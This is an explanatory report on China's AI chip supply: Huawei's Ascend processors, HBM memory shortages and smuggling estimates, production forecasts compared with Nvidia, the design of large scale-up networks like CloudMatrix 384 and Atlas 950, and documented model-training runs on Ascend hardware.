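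The memory shortage has raised prices. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), a Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. At that price, the four stacks in Huawei's best chip would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The Standard reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have raised their chip prices by 20% to 50%.

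### One processor with two kinds of memory

Huawei responded by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same compute dies. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of slower memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of HBM that delivers 4 terabytes a second.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory has little effect on performance. During decode, a 950PR running a model with 100 gigabytes of parameters could write at most 16 words a second for one user, compared with 40 for the 950DT. Using the 950PR for prefill leaves the scarce HBM for decode, which needs it.

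Epoch AI infers that Huawei's 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory that CXMT already mass-produces, because the chip has low bandwidth and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Tom's Hardware, however, describes a Huawei card built on the 950PR as having 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, and it may be using the term for a custom design between the two types.

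Huawei's Ascend 950DT reached the company's cloud service in August 2026. According to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), some companies that switched to Ascend in the two months before December must wait until the second half of 2027 for delivery. UDN also reports that DeepSeek measured the 950DT's inference speed at 30% to 40% of that of Nvidia's Blackwell B200. This is plausible because inference depends on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has about 22% of the B200's peak arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth. Large 950DT systems for training were still in testing.

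### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by calculating how many chips could be made with the memory from each source. The H100e column below uses Epoch AI's chip speeds to convert each row to H100 equivalents.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, including HBM saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
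| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

By the same estimate, Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even if every uncertainty favoured Huawei. Still, Huawei's 880,000 H100e would almost match Zakaria's April estimate for all the chips that Chinese companies had made. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million units.

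The rows are not equally reliable. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated smuggling by treating unusual revenue increases at two Samsung distributors as illicit sales and converting them at $15 per gigabyte, a method it calls highly speculative. The third row depends on CXMT and XMC already making HBM in quantity, but Tom's Hardware's November survey contradicts this and found no confirmed production at XMC. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100e. But the 950DT is on sale, so Huawei must be getting HBM from somewhere, and it may be using more smuggled memory than the model includes.

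More than 40% of the 2026 total depends on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once. Epoch AI therefore also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allowed five months from wafer to finished chip and assumed Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM would fall from 75% to 65% as other chip designers grew.

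| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 million | 0.5% |
| 2026, all sources | 0.88 million | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

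Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years, but Nvidia would quadruple its own to nearly 100 million H100e. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei could with Chinese HBM in 2028. The smuggling scenario would require more than $40 billion worth of memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Huawei's gap with Nvidia in total computing power comes mostly from memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 processor performance matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, for a gap of about 100 times. More memory will therefore help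 Huawei less and less unless its processors also improve. Huawei would do somewhat better in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

The 2030 estimate is much rougher. It assumes that China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications the company has not published.

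### More optimistic forecasts

Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or roughly 4 million H100e. They estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that the Ascend line needed at most 20,000 a month. The yields in the die-size table support their view that the supply of processor dies does not limit production. At those yields, making all 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's figure would take only about 5,000 wafers a month.

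But the figure of 5 million was based on an unlimited supply of HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Patel and colleagues expected 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. They also thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, so they did not foresee that Huawei would put it in half of its 2026 output. HBM is therefore the bottleneck in both forecasts, which would differ in practice only if China got far more HBM or found far more use for chips without it.

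Huawei plans to launch its 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late in the year, followed by the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each generation would have about twice the computing power of the previous one. Before this change, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950. The earlier 960DT launch would cut that gap to about nine times.

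A faster launch doesn't guarantee more chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so Huawei would have to double the chip's speed mostly by adding silicon to each package, which raises the chance that a defect ruins the package. Stan relays a report that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, which US rules bar both companies from selling to China. Huawei also argues that it can make up for weaker chips by joining up to 100,000 of them in one cluster, but that requires more chips.

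### Other Chinese designers

Cambricon is the main domestic alternative to Huawei and has reported deals with Alibaba and ByteDance. Others include Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. Zhonghao Xinying, a start-up, has modelled its chip on Google's TPU, a processor built specifically for AI. Biren's experience shows how much a designer depends on its foundry. Its BR100 was reportedly the fastest data-centre chip on the market when it came out in 2022, according to Blablová and Rahman, but export restrictions on TSMC's wafers kept Biren from selling it in large numbers.

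These companies compete with Huawei for the same supplies. MERICS points out that they all depend on SMIC, although Huawei is building its own factories, which could free some of SMIC's capacity for the others. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, puts SMIC's capacity at 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, but that figure covers all its processes, and most are too old for AI chips. HBM is scarcer than SMIC's capacity, and as long as it is, a new designer mostly takes memory from another Chinese company. Designers add to China's total supply of AI chips only if they can do without HBM. Some are trying large quantities of ordinary server memory, and others want to bond memory directly onto the processor.

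### Stacking dies

Huawei's long-term answer to low transistor density is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another. The factory joins the layers through tiny copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding. Stacking doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area and shortens the wires between them, so signals arrive sooner. Most of the bonding tools fall outside US export controls, and Chinese companies have long experience packaging chips.

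Huawei is using stacking in phone processors first. It says that its partly stacked 2026 Kirin chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one, uses 41% less power and runs 13% faster. Epoch AI notes that Huawei measured the power and speed gains at different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

Stacking dies is much harder for AI chips than for phone chips. In an example from Epoch AI, a phone die of 137 square millimetres has a 70% yield. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a 12% yield. If a factory bonded pairs of dies without testing them first, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of the large ones. Testing dies before bonding avoids part of that loss. Heat is also a problem, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip draws hundreds.

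Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend chip, the 990, in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack much denser dies. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the 970 and 980 will have a new "Tao architecture", which could mean that stacking starts earlier. But the name probably refers to what Epoch AI calls Tau Scaling, Huawei's wider programme for cutting the time that chips spend moving and processing data. LogicFolding, the stacking method, is only one part of that programme, so the 970 and 980 may not be stacked.

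### China's own EUV machine

Chinese-made EUV scanners would remove the need for most multi-patterning. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs cites Reuters' sources who say a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

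A working chip would still be far from mass production, which needs bright light, near-perfect mirrors and machines that run day and night. In the autumn of 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that early versions of one ASML scanner had 125 to 150 watts, which was too little for volume production. It adds that Langdao apparently measured its output at the source, before the mirrors absorb some of the light. Langdao expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the light source. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that China could demonstrate a machine once but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within a decade.

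## How do many weaker chips do the work of fewer strong ones?

Chinese factories can't make chips that run as fast as Nvidia's, so Huawei connects more of them with fast links and sells each group as a single machine. Nvidia also links its chips, but in much smaller groups. Huawei's groups match or beat Nvidia's on total speed and memory, but they use more electricity and floor space and need a more complicated network.

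### How developers divide a model among chips

DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Each Ascend 910C chip has two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's systems. The parameters alone therefore need six chips, and the KV cache needs additional memory. R1 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which some layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token activates only a few of them.

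Developers combine several ways of dividing the work. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, a Huawei paper on network design, estimated how much data each one moves when Huawei trains one of its own MoE models:

| Method | What each chip or group holds | What it sends | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, which the chips add together | 52.9% |
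| Sequence parallelism | A stretch of a long text | Intermediate results for that stretch | 44.1% |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to experts and back | 1.5% |
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and its own training text | Proposed changes to the parameters | 1.3% |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of one layer for the next | 0.1% |

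Tensor and sequence parallelism cause 97% of the traffic, and tensor parallelism usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Data parallelism connects distant groups of chips but sends little data between them.

A chip often can't start its next calculation until results arrive from the others. If it can't overlap the two, the share of time it spends computing is:

busy share = computing time ÷ (computing time + exchange time)

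In Huawei's example, one tensor-parallel exchange moves 360 megabytes. That takes 0.9 milliseconds at 400 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of a 910C's links, and 7.2 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of an ordinary data-centre network. If the chip computes for 5 milliseconds between exchanges, it is busy 85% of the time with the fast link and 41% with the slow one. A chip a third as fast would compute for 15 milliseconds, so even the slow link would keep it busy 68% of the time. A weaker chip therefore needs less bandwidth to stay equally busy, though a developer needs more chips to do the same work.

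### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 CPUs into one scale-up domain. Twelve of its 16 racks hold a total of 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, and the other four hold switches (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*).

Data going from one server to another passes through a switch on the sending server's circuit board, a switch in one of the four switch racks, and a switch on the receiving server's board. Each server has seven switch chips, and each of these links to 16 chips in the switch racks. Each rack chip has 48 ports, one for every server. The links out of a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server.

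The delay varies more. Zuo and colleagues put the extra delay between servers at less than a microsecond. *UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nanjing University and Huawei, reports measured delays of 929 nanoseconds for chips that share a first-tier switch and 2,500 nanoseconds for chips whose data must also cross the second tier, a difference of about 1.6 microseconds.

In CloudMatrix, the CPUs' memory forms a shared pool that every Ascend chip can read. In a conventional cluster, a chip reads its own server's memory at about 256 gigabytes a second and another server's at about 25, so when a user continues a conversation, the software tries to send the request to the server that already holds the conversation's KV cache. In CloudMatrix, any free chip can handle the request, which makes it easier to keep all the chips in use.

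Copper cables can't easily connect 16 racks at these speeds, so Huawei used optical links, which need transceivers to convert electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers running at 400 gigabits a second, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives their speed as 800. The lower speed fits the chip's specifications. Each chip can send 2,800 gigabits a second, which takes seven 400-gigabit links, and a transceiver at both ends of each link makes 14 per chip, the number in Patel and colleagues' summary. They describe every link as optical, but Epoch AI says Huawei used copper inside the racks.

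Nvidia announced a similar machine in 2022, with 256 H100s and optical links. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because the transceivers and the second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

### How CloudMatrix compares with Nvidia's rack

The usual comparison is with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The table uses SemiAnalysis's figures as reproduced by Tom's Hardware. The last two columns divide Huawei's value by Nvidia's.

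| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio, whole system | Ratio, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 | |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (thousand trillion operations a second) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| HBM capacity (terabytes) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| HBM bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| Link bandwidth, one way (terabytes a second) | 65 | 134 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
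| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 | 0.72 |

Each Ascend chip does 31% of a Blackwell chip's arithmetic on 72% of its power, so CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's system. The original article gives slightly worse ratios, 4.1 times the total power and 2.5 times the electricity per operation, which would imply that Nvidia's system draws about 136 kilowatts instead of 145. An earlier SemiAnalysis estimate put the NVL72 rack alone at 123.6 kilowatts. That would raise the ratio per operation to 2.7, but the CloudMatrix figure also covers networking and storage.

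Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for work that depends on memory. CloudMatrix uses 1.8 times as much power as Nvidia's rack per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per terabyte of HBM, so it suits decode better than its arithmetic speed suggests.

The fast network raises utilisation, because developers can divide a model among more chips without leaving them idle for long. It doesn't raise the chips' peak speed. The 384 Ascends would have the same combined peak in 48 unconnected servers, and matching the peak of one Nvidia rack still takes about 231 of them. Patel and colleagues argue that the extra power consumption matters little in China, but a larger domain doesn't relieve the country's shortage of chips.

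### Full-speed and layered networks

According to *SURMA* (2026), another paper on communication software, each of the 72 processors in Nvidia's rack has a 50-gigabyte-a-second link to each of 18 switch chips, so any two processors are connected by 18 parallel paths. Engineers call the network non-blocking because all 72 processors can send at their full 900 gigabytes a second at once.

Connecting all the chips in a domain at full speed becomes expensive when the domain outgrows a single tier of switches, because half of each first-tier switch's ports then have to connect to the second tier. In an example from the Hot Chips conference's *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025), preserving full speed triples the number of switches and adds 10,368 signal lanes. A designer can save money by giving the second tier less bandwidth.

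Huawei's CloudMatrix connects all its chips at full speed, but its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD (Huawei's name for a large scale-up domain), does not. The Atlas 950 connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. According to Epoch AI, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and a further layer of switches joins eight groups.

The design, from *UB-Mesh*, connects neighbouring chips directly, mostly over copper cables about a metre long. Bandwidth falls with distance because most training traffic stays local. Liao and colleagues calculate that the design needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a non-blocking network. In their tests, training performance fell by at most 7%. That result depends on traffic like that in the first table, and a job that sent data evenly to all 8,192 chips would probably lose more.

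Huawei advertises a total bandwidth of 16.3 petabytes a second for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). That is 2 terabytes a second for each of its 8,192 chips, or 1 terabyte in each direction, slightly more than a Blackwell chip's 0.9. But Epoch AI notes that this is only how fast a chip can put data into the network. The data may then have to share narrower links with traffic from many other chips.

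Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of each chip's 1 terabyte a second of bandwidth led out of its rack, and a quarter of that led out of its 1,024-chip group. If all the chips sent data to other racks in their group at the same time, each would get about 250 gigabytes a second. If they all sent data to other groups, each would get about 60, less than the 100 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips get between racks. Even neighbouring chips don't have a direct 1-terabyte link, because each chip divides its connections among several neighbours. Huawei's routing software sends data along several paths at once to use more of the total bandwidth.

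Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between individual pairs of chips or the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which half of the system can send data to the other half. Nvidia's rack has a bisection bandwidth of 32 terabytes a second, with 36 chips sending 900 gigabytes a second each. A non-blocking Atlas 950 would reach about 4,100 terabytes a second, so the actual figure would show how much bandwidth Huawei gave up. Epoch AI also considers the evidence from production workloads too thin to show that Huawei's systems make up for their weaker chips.

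### Has the Atlas 950 shipped?

Huawei planned to roll out the Atlas 950 SuperPoD commercially in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Techzine, *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*). It first displayed the machine publicly in July (Li, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, 2026). In September the company said the Ascend 950 SuperPoD had entered large-scale commercial use (Global Times, *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, 2026). Huawei's cloud service based on the Ascend 950 was due to start on 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026).

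None of these reports identifies a customer using all 8,192 chips. Huawei planned to show a system with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets at a conference in October, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). A machine of that size is a single group, so it doesn't need the top layer of switches, where traffic is most likely to slow down. Ascend 950 systems have probably shipped, but full-size ones may not have.

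CloudMatrix is much better established. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, as it also calls these domains, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would contain about 60% of the 650,000 910Cs in Zakaria's April estimate.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large domains

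R1 has 256 experts in each MoE layer and sends each token to eight of them. A chip that holds several experts has to run them one after another. Zuo and colleagues instead spread a layer over 320 dies, or 160 chips, with one expert on each die. The 64 dies beyond the first 256 hold copies of busy experts and of a shared expert that processes every token. This layout combines the memory bandwidth of many chips, which decode needs.

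The whole group has to fit inside one scale-up domain, because any chip may need to send tokens to any other. CloudMatrix has room for two such groups, while a 72-chip Nvidia rack couldn't hold one. But Nvidia's systems don't need to spread the experts across as many chips, because each chip reads its memory 2.5 times as fast as an Ascend 910C and can run more experts in the same time.

The messages are small. A token travels to an expert as 7,168 numbers, which fill 7.5 kilobytes after compression, and the result comes back as 14 kilobytes. Sending 7.5 kilobytes takes a 910C about 19 nanoseconds, far less than the 929 to 2,500 nanoseconds that the data spends on the way, so for a single message the delay matters more than the bandwidth. (Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of messages are only two bytes long. That can't describe the tokens themselves, and may include the signals that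 coordinate the exchange.)

Bandwidth still matters because the chips send so many messages. In Huawei's set-up, each die handles up to 96 tokens at a time and sends each one to eight experts, so a chip can send about 11.5 megabytes per layer. Sending that much takes 29 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 230 on a network that carries 50 gigabytes a second. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of traffic took up about 47% of MoE models' running time. In Huawei's training example, however, it makes up only 1.5% of the data.

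The Atlas 950's 8,192-chip domain is far larger than a model like R1 needs. A group of 160 chips would fill two and a half racks, so serving R1 wouldn't use the long-distance connections between the other racks. Those connections would matter more for training or for models with many more experts.

### What large domains cost

Failures become more frequent as the number of links grows:

time between failures = average time between failures of one link ÷ number of links

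Liao and colleagues calculate that if each link failed once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have at least one failure every 30 minutes, which implies about one link per chip. They also estimate that such a cluster has around a million optical modules. If each module failed at the same rate, there would be a failure in less than every three minutes. At that rate, CloudMatrix's 3,456 links (6,912 transceivers) would produce one link failure about every 13 hours. Data can usually take another route, so a failure would reduce bandwidth somewhat but need not stop the machine.

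*UB-Mesh* reduces this risk by replacing most optical links with copper, which is cheaper and more reliable over short distances. It also adds a spare chip to every rack of 64, which keeps 1.5% of the chips out of regular use. Optical links also use a lot of electricity. Huawei says its planned 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system will replace 40,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 new units placed close to the processors. This would save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

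Large domains also take up a lot of space. CloudMatrix fills 16 racks but has 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of a single Nvidia rack. A full Atlas 950 would fill 160 cabinets and cover about 1,000 square metres. Based on Epoch AI's figures for chip speed, about 17 racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell B300 would match the Atlas 950's peak arithmetic speed.

The software also takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues found that Huawei's standard communication library left much of CloudMatrix's bandwidth unused, because processor cores repeatedly waited for all the others to catch up. One such synchronisation step could take about 15% of the running time. The library also ignored the difference in delay between near and distant chips. Their replacement lets cores proceed as soon as their data arrives and accounts for distance when assigning work. It cut the time for exchanging tokens by up to 52%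 and the time to write each token by up to 11%. They tested it on at most 256 dies, a third of one CloudMatrix. The Atlas 950 has more layers and greater distances between chips, so its software will have to manage larger differences in delay.

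## Can a leading model be trained on restricted or domestic chips?

Chinese developers have already trained leading models on Nvidia chips limited by US export rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, whose chip-to-chip links Nvidia had slowed for the Chinese market, and Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their best models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It is less clear that leading models can be trained on Chinese-made chips. Huawei and its partners report pre-training several large models on Ascend processors, but no outside group has published a replication, and DeepSeek reportedly gave up an attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend.

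### Why pre-training is harder than inference

A company can split inference among many small groups of chips, each serving its own users. If one group breaks down, the rest keep working. In pre-training, however, all the chips work on a single model. After each batch of text, they combine the parameter changes each has calculated, and none can start the next batch until the slowest chip has finished.

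If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours. Each failure stops the whole run until the software swaps in a spare chip and reloads the last saved copy of the model. On a platform that fails too often or restarts too slowly, a run may never finish.

Small arithmetic errors also matter more in training than in inference. Chips round numbers to 16 bits or fewer, and two types of chip can round the same calculation differently. A slightly wrong result during inference affects one answer, but during training it changes the parameters, and all later steps build on that change. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, may suddenly jump, or the model may end up weaker than it should be.

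Missing software is another obstacle. A developer needs a low-level routine, called an operator, for every type of calculation in the model. Training needs more operators than inference because the chips must also work backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. Nvidia supplies its operators through CUDA, the software platform most AI developers write for. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

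*MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on models that handle images and text, concedes that CANN has the core functions but lacks rarer operators, third-party tools and a community like CUDA's. Programs written for CUDA can't use an Ascend chip's capabilities directly, and quickly converted code runs slowly. CANN's operators for convolution, a calculation used on images, proved inefficient, so the team rewrote the convolutions as matrix multiplications.

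Developers who write new operators must also check that the operators give correct results. Chen and colleagues ran hundreds of inputs through both their software and a standard program, and the results differed by no more than 0.5%. They then trained models with their software and with a common tool for Nvidia chips, and the scores were within 1.5 points of each other. China Telecom and Huawei describe similar checks on single operators and whole training runs in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025).

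### The documented runs

The two most detailed accounts of pre-training on Ascend are *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), both from Huawei's Pangu team. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's post-training of DeepSeek's V4 model. *AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports ByteDance's tests of training software on a chip that resembles an Ascend.

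| Run | What the developer trained | Parameters | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | A whole model | 135 billion | 8,192 | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | A whole model | 718 billion | about 6,000 | 30% |
| SLAI T-Rex | An existing model, post-training only | 1.6 trillion | about 1,000 | 34% |
| AsyncHZP, dense model | Nothing lasting (speed tests) | 36 billion | 256 to 1,024 | 42% to 46% |
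| AsyncHZP, MoE model | Nothing lasting (speed tests) | 100 billion | 384 | 27% |

China Telecom and Huawei write that they trained TeleChat3-MoE, a family of models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, "end-to-end" on a cluster of Ascend chips. That phrase does not always include pre-training. Chen and colleagues also use it for MindVL, but they built its 671-billion-parameter version from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had pre-trained on Nvidia chips. They then trained it on about 106 billion tokens of image and text data, less than 1% of the tokens Huawei used for Pangu Ultra.

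### How Huawei trained Pangu Ultra

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens: 12 trillion for general training, 0.8 trillion of mostly mathematics and code, and 0.4 trillion that included many practice questions. The model is dense, meaning each token passes through all 135 billion parameters. This makes the load on each chip more predictable than in a mixture-of-experts model, where it depends on the text.

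Huawei first split the work across 8,192 chips by running 128 copies of the model in parallel, dividing each copy into eight stages of layers, and spreading each stage over eight chips. The eight chips in each stage sit in one server with fast links. The lighter traffic between stages travels over the network between servers, which gives each chip 25 gigabytes a second.

Dividing a model into stages creates idle time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. The idle share is:

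idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + batches)

Here "batches" means the number of small batches each copy processes before it updates the parameters. With 8 stages and 16 batches, the chips would wait 7 ÷ 23, or 30%, of the time. Adding copies increases this share because each copy gets fewer batches.

Huawei therefore cut the layers into 48 thin slices and gave each group of eight chips six slices from different depths of the model. Each wait then lasted only as long as one slice took. This had the same effect as having 96 batches, so the idle share fell to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%. After some load balancing, utilisation reached about 43%.

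The engineers then rewrote several operators. Normally a chip finishes a matrix multiplication before it sends the result to its neighbours. Huawei split both jobs into small pieces, so that the chip can send the first results while it computes later ones. A single operator now handles attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, and accesses memory less often. For texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Huawei also changed how it divides documents among chips so that each chip has the same amount of work.

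These changes raised utilisation from 43% to 52%, which gets about a fifth more work out of the same chips. Huawei calls this a 9% relative improvement, but 9 is the gain in percentage points.

The team also had to stop the loss from jumping, a common problem in models with many layers. It scaled down the output of each of the 94 layers, so that at the start of training a layer adds only 3% to 4.5% of what it otherwise would. In a test on a model with 13 billion parameters, the loss jumped repeatedly under the usual design but not under the new one, and the full run had no jumps. Developers who use Nvidia chips face the same problem, so we learn little about Ascend from this success.

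Huawei doesn't report how long the run took. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives an estimate:

total operations = 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

useful speed = 8,192 chips × 376 trillion × 0.52 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ a second

running time ≈ 6.7 million seconds ≈ 77 days

The figure of 376 trillion operations per second is the 16-bit speed that Chen and colleagues list for one version of the Ascend 910B, probably the chip in this cluster. At 43% utilisation, the run would have taken 93 days. Huawei also does not report the number of chip failures or restarts, which would be the best measure of the platform's stability.

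After post-training, Pangu Ultra scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for DeepSeek's R1. Some of its scores from before post-training look too high. It got 97% on RACE-High, a reading test on which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 50% to 57%. A gap that wide probably comes from a different test format or from similar questions in the training data. Huawei planned to offer the model to its commercial customers, so outside researchers can't easily check its scores.

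### Mixture-of-experts models

Pangu Ultra MoE is closer in design to DeepSeek's models, and Huawei chose its shape to suit the Ascend 910B. That chip has a lot of arithmetic speed for its memory and link bandwidth, so it does best with models that do a lot of computation relative to the data they move. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs and picked one with 61 wide layers. In the simulation, it trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical design with 66 layers. The simulated time for one training step was 15.5 seconds, but the real cluster took 17.2.

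Even so, an early version on about 4,000 chips used only 18.9% of their peak speed. Huawei found three causes and changed the software to deal with each:

- Chips sent tokens to their experts in the same way whether the destination was in the same server or another one. The new software handles the slow traffic between servers separately from the fast traffic inside them, and the chips keep calculating meanwhile.
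- Intermediate results filled the chips' memory. The software now recalculates some of them when it needs them and moves others to the server's main memory for a while.
- Some experts received far more tokens than others. The software now predicts the load and moves experts between chips to even it out.

Utilisation rose to 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, which together processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that speed, processing a data set the size of Pangu Ultra's would take about 105 days.

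The ByteDance tests are the closest thing to an outside check on these figures. Bai and colleagues don't name their chip, but its 64 gigabytes of memory and speed of more than 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second are similar to a 910B's. They say shortages had made the usual training clusters very hard to get. They measured 27% for a mixture-of-experts model, near Huawei's 30%, and 42% to 46% for a dense model, somewhat below Huawei's 52%. But they measured only speed, and their largest test used an eighth as many chips as Pangu Ultra, so the results can't show whether a cluster would keep running for three months.

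### Post-training DeepSeek-V4

The Shenzhen institute worked with V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4. Its 1.6 trillion parameters are hard to fit into memory because, during training, chips must store each parameter along with its proposed change and running averages of past changes. Together these take 18 bytes per parameter in the set-up that Bai and colleagues describe, or 28.8 terabytes in total. That would fill 225 Ascend 910C chips, before counting intermediate results.

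The institute used Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems. The Shenzhen government claims that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs did the post-training (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was presumably the same project.

*SLAI T-Rex* reports utilisation of only 11.67% with publicly available settings. Communication took 52% of the running time. Of that communication, 48% was adding up partial results and proposed parameter changes, 37% was passing results between stages, and only 15% was traffic between experts, because CloudMatrix has fast links.

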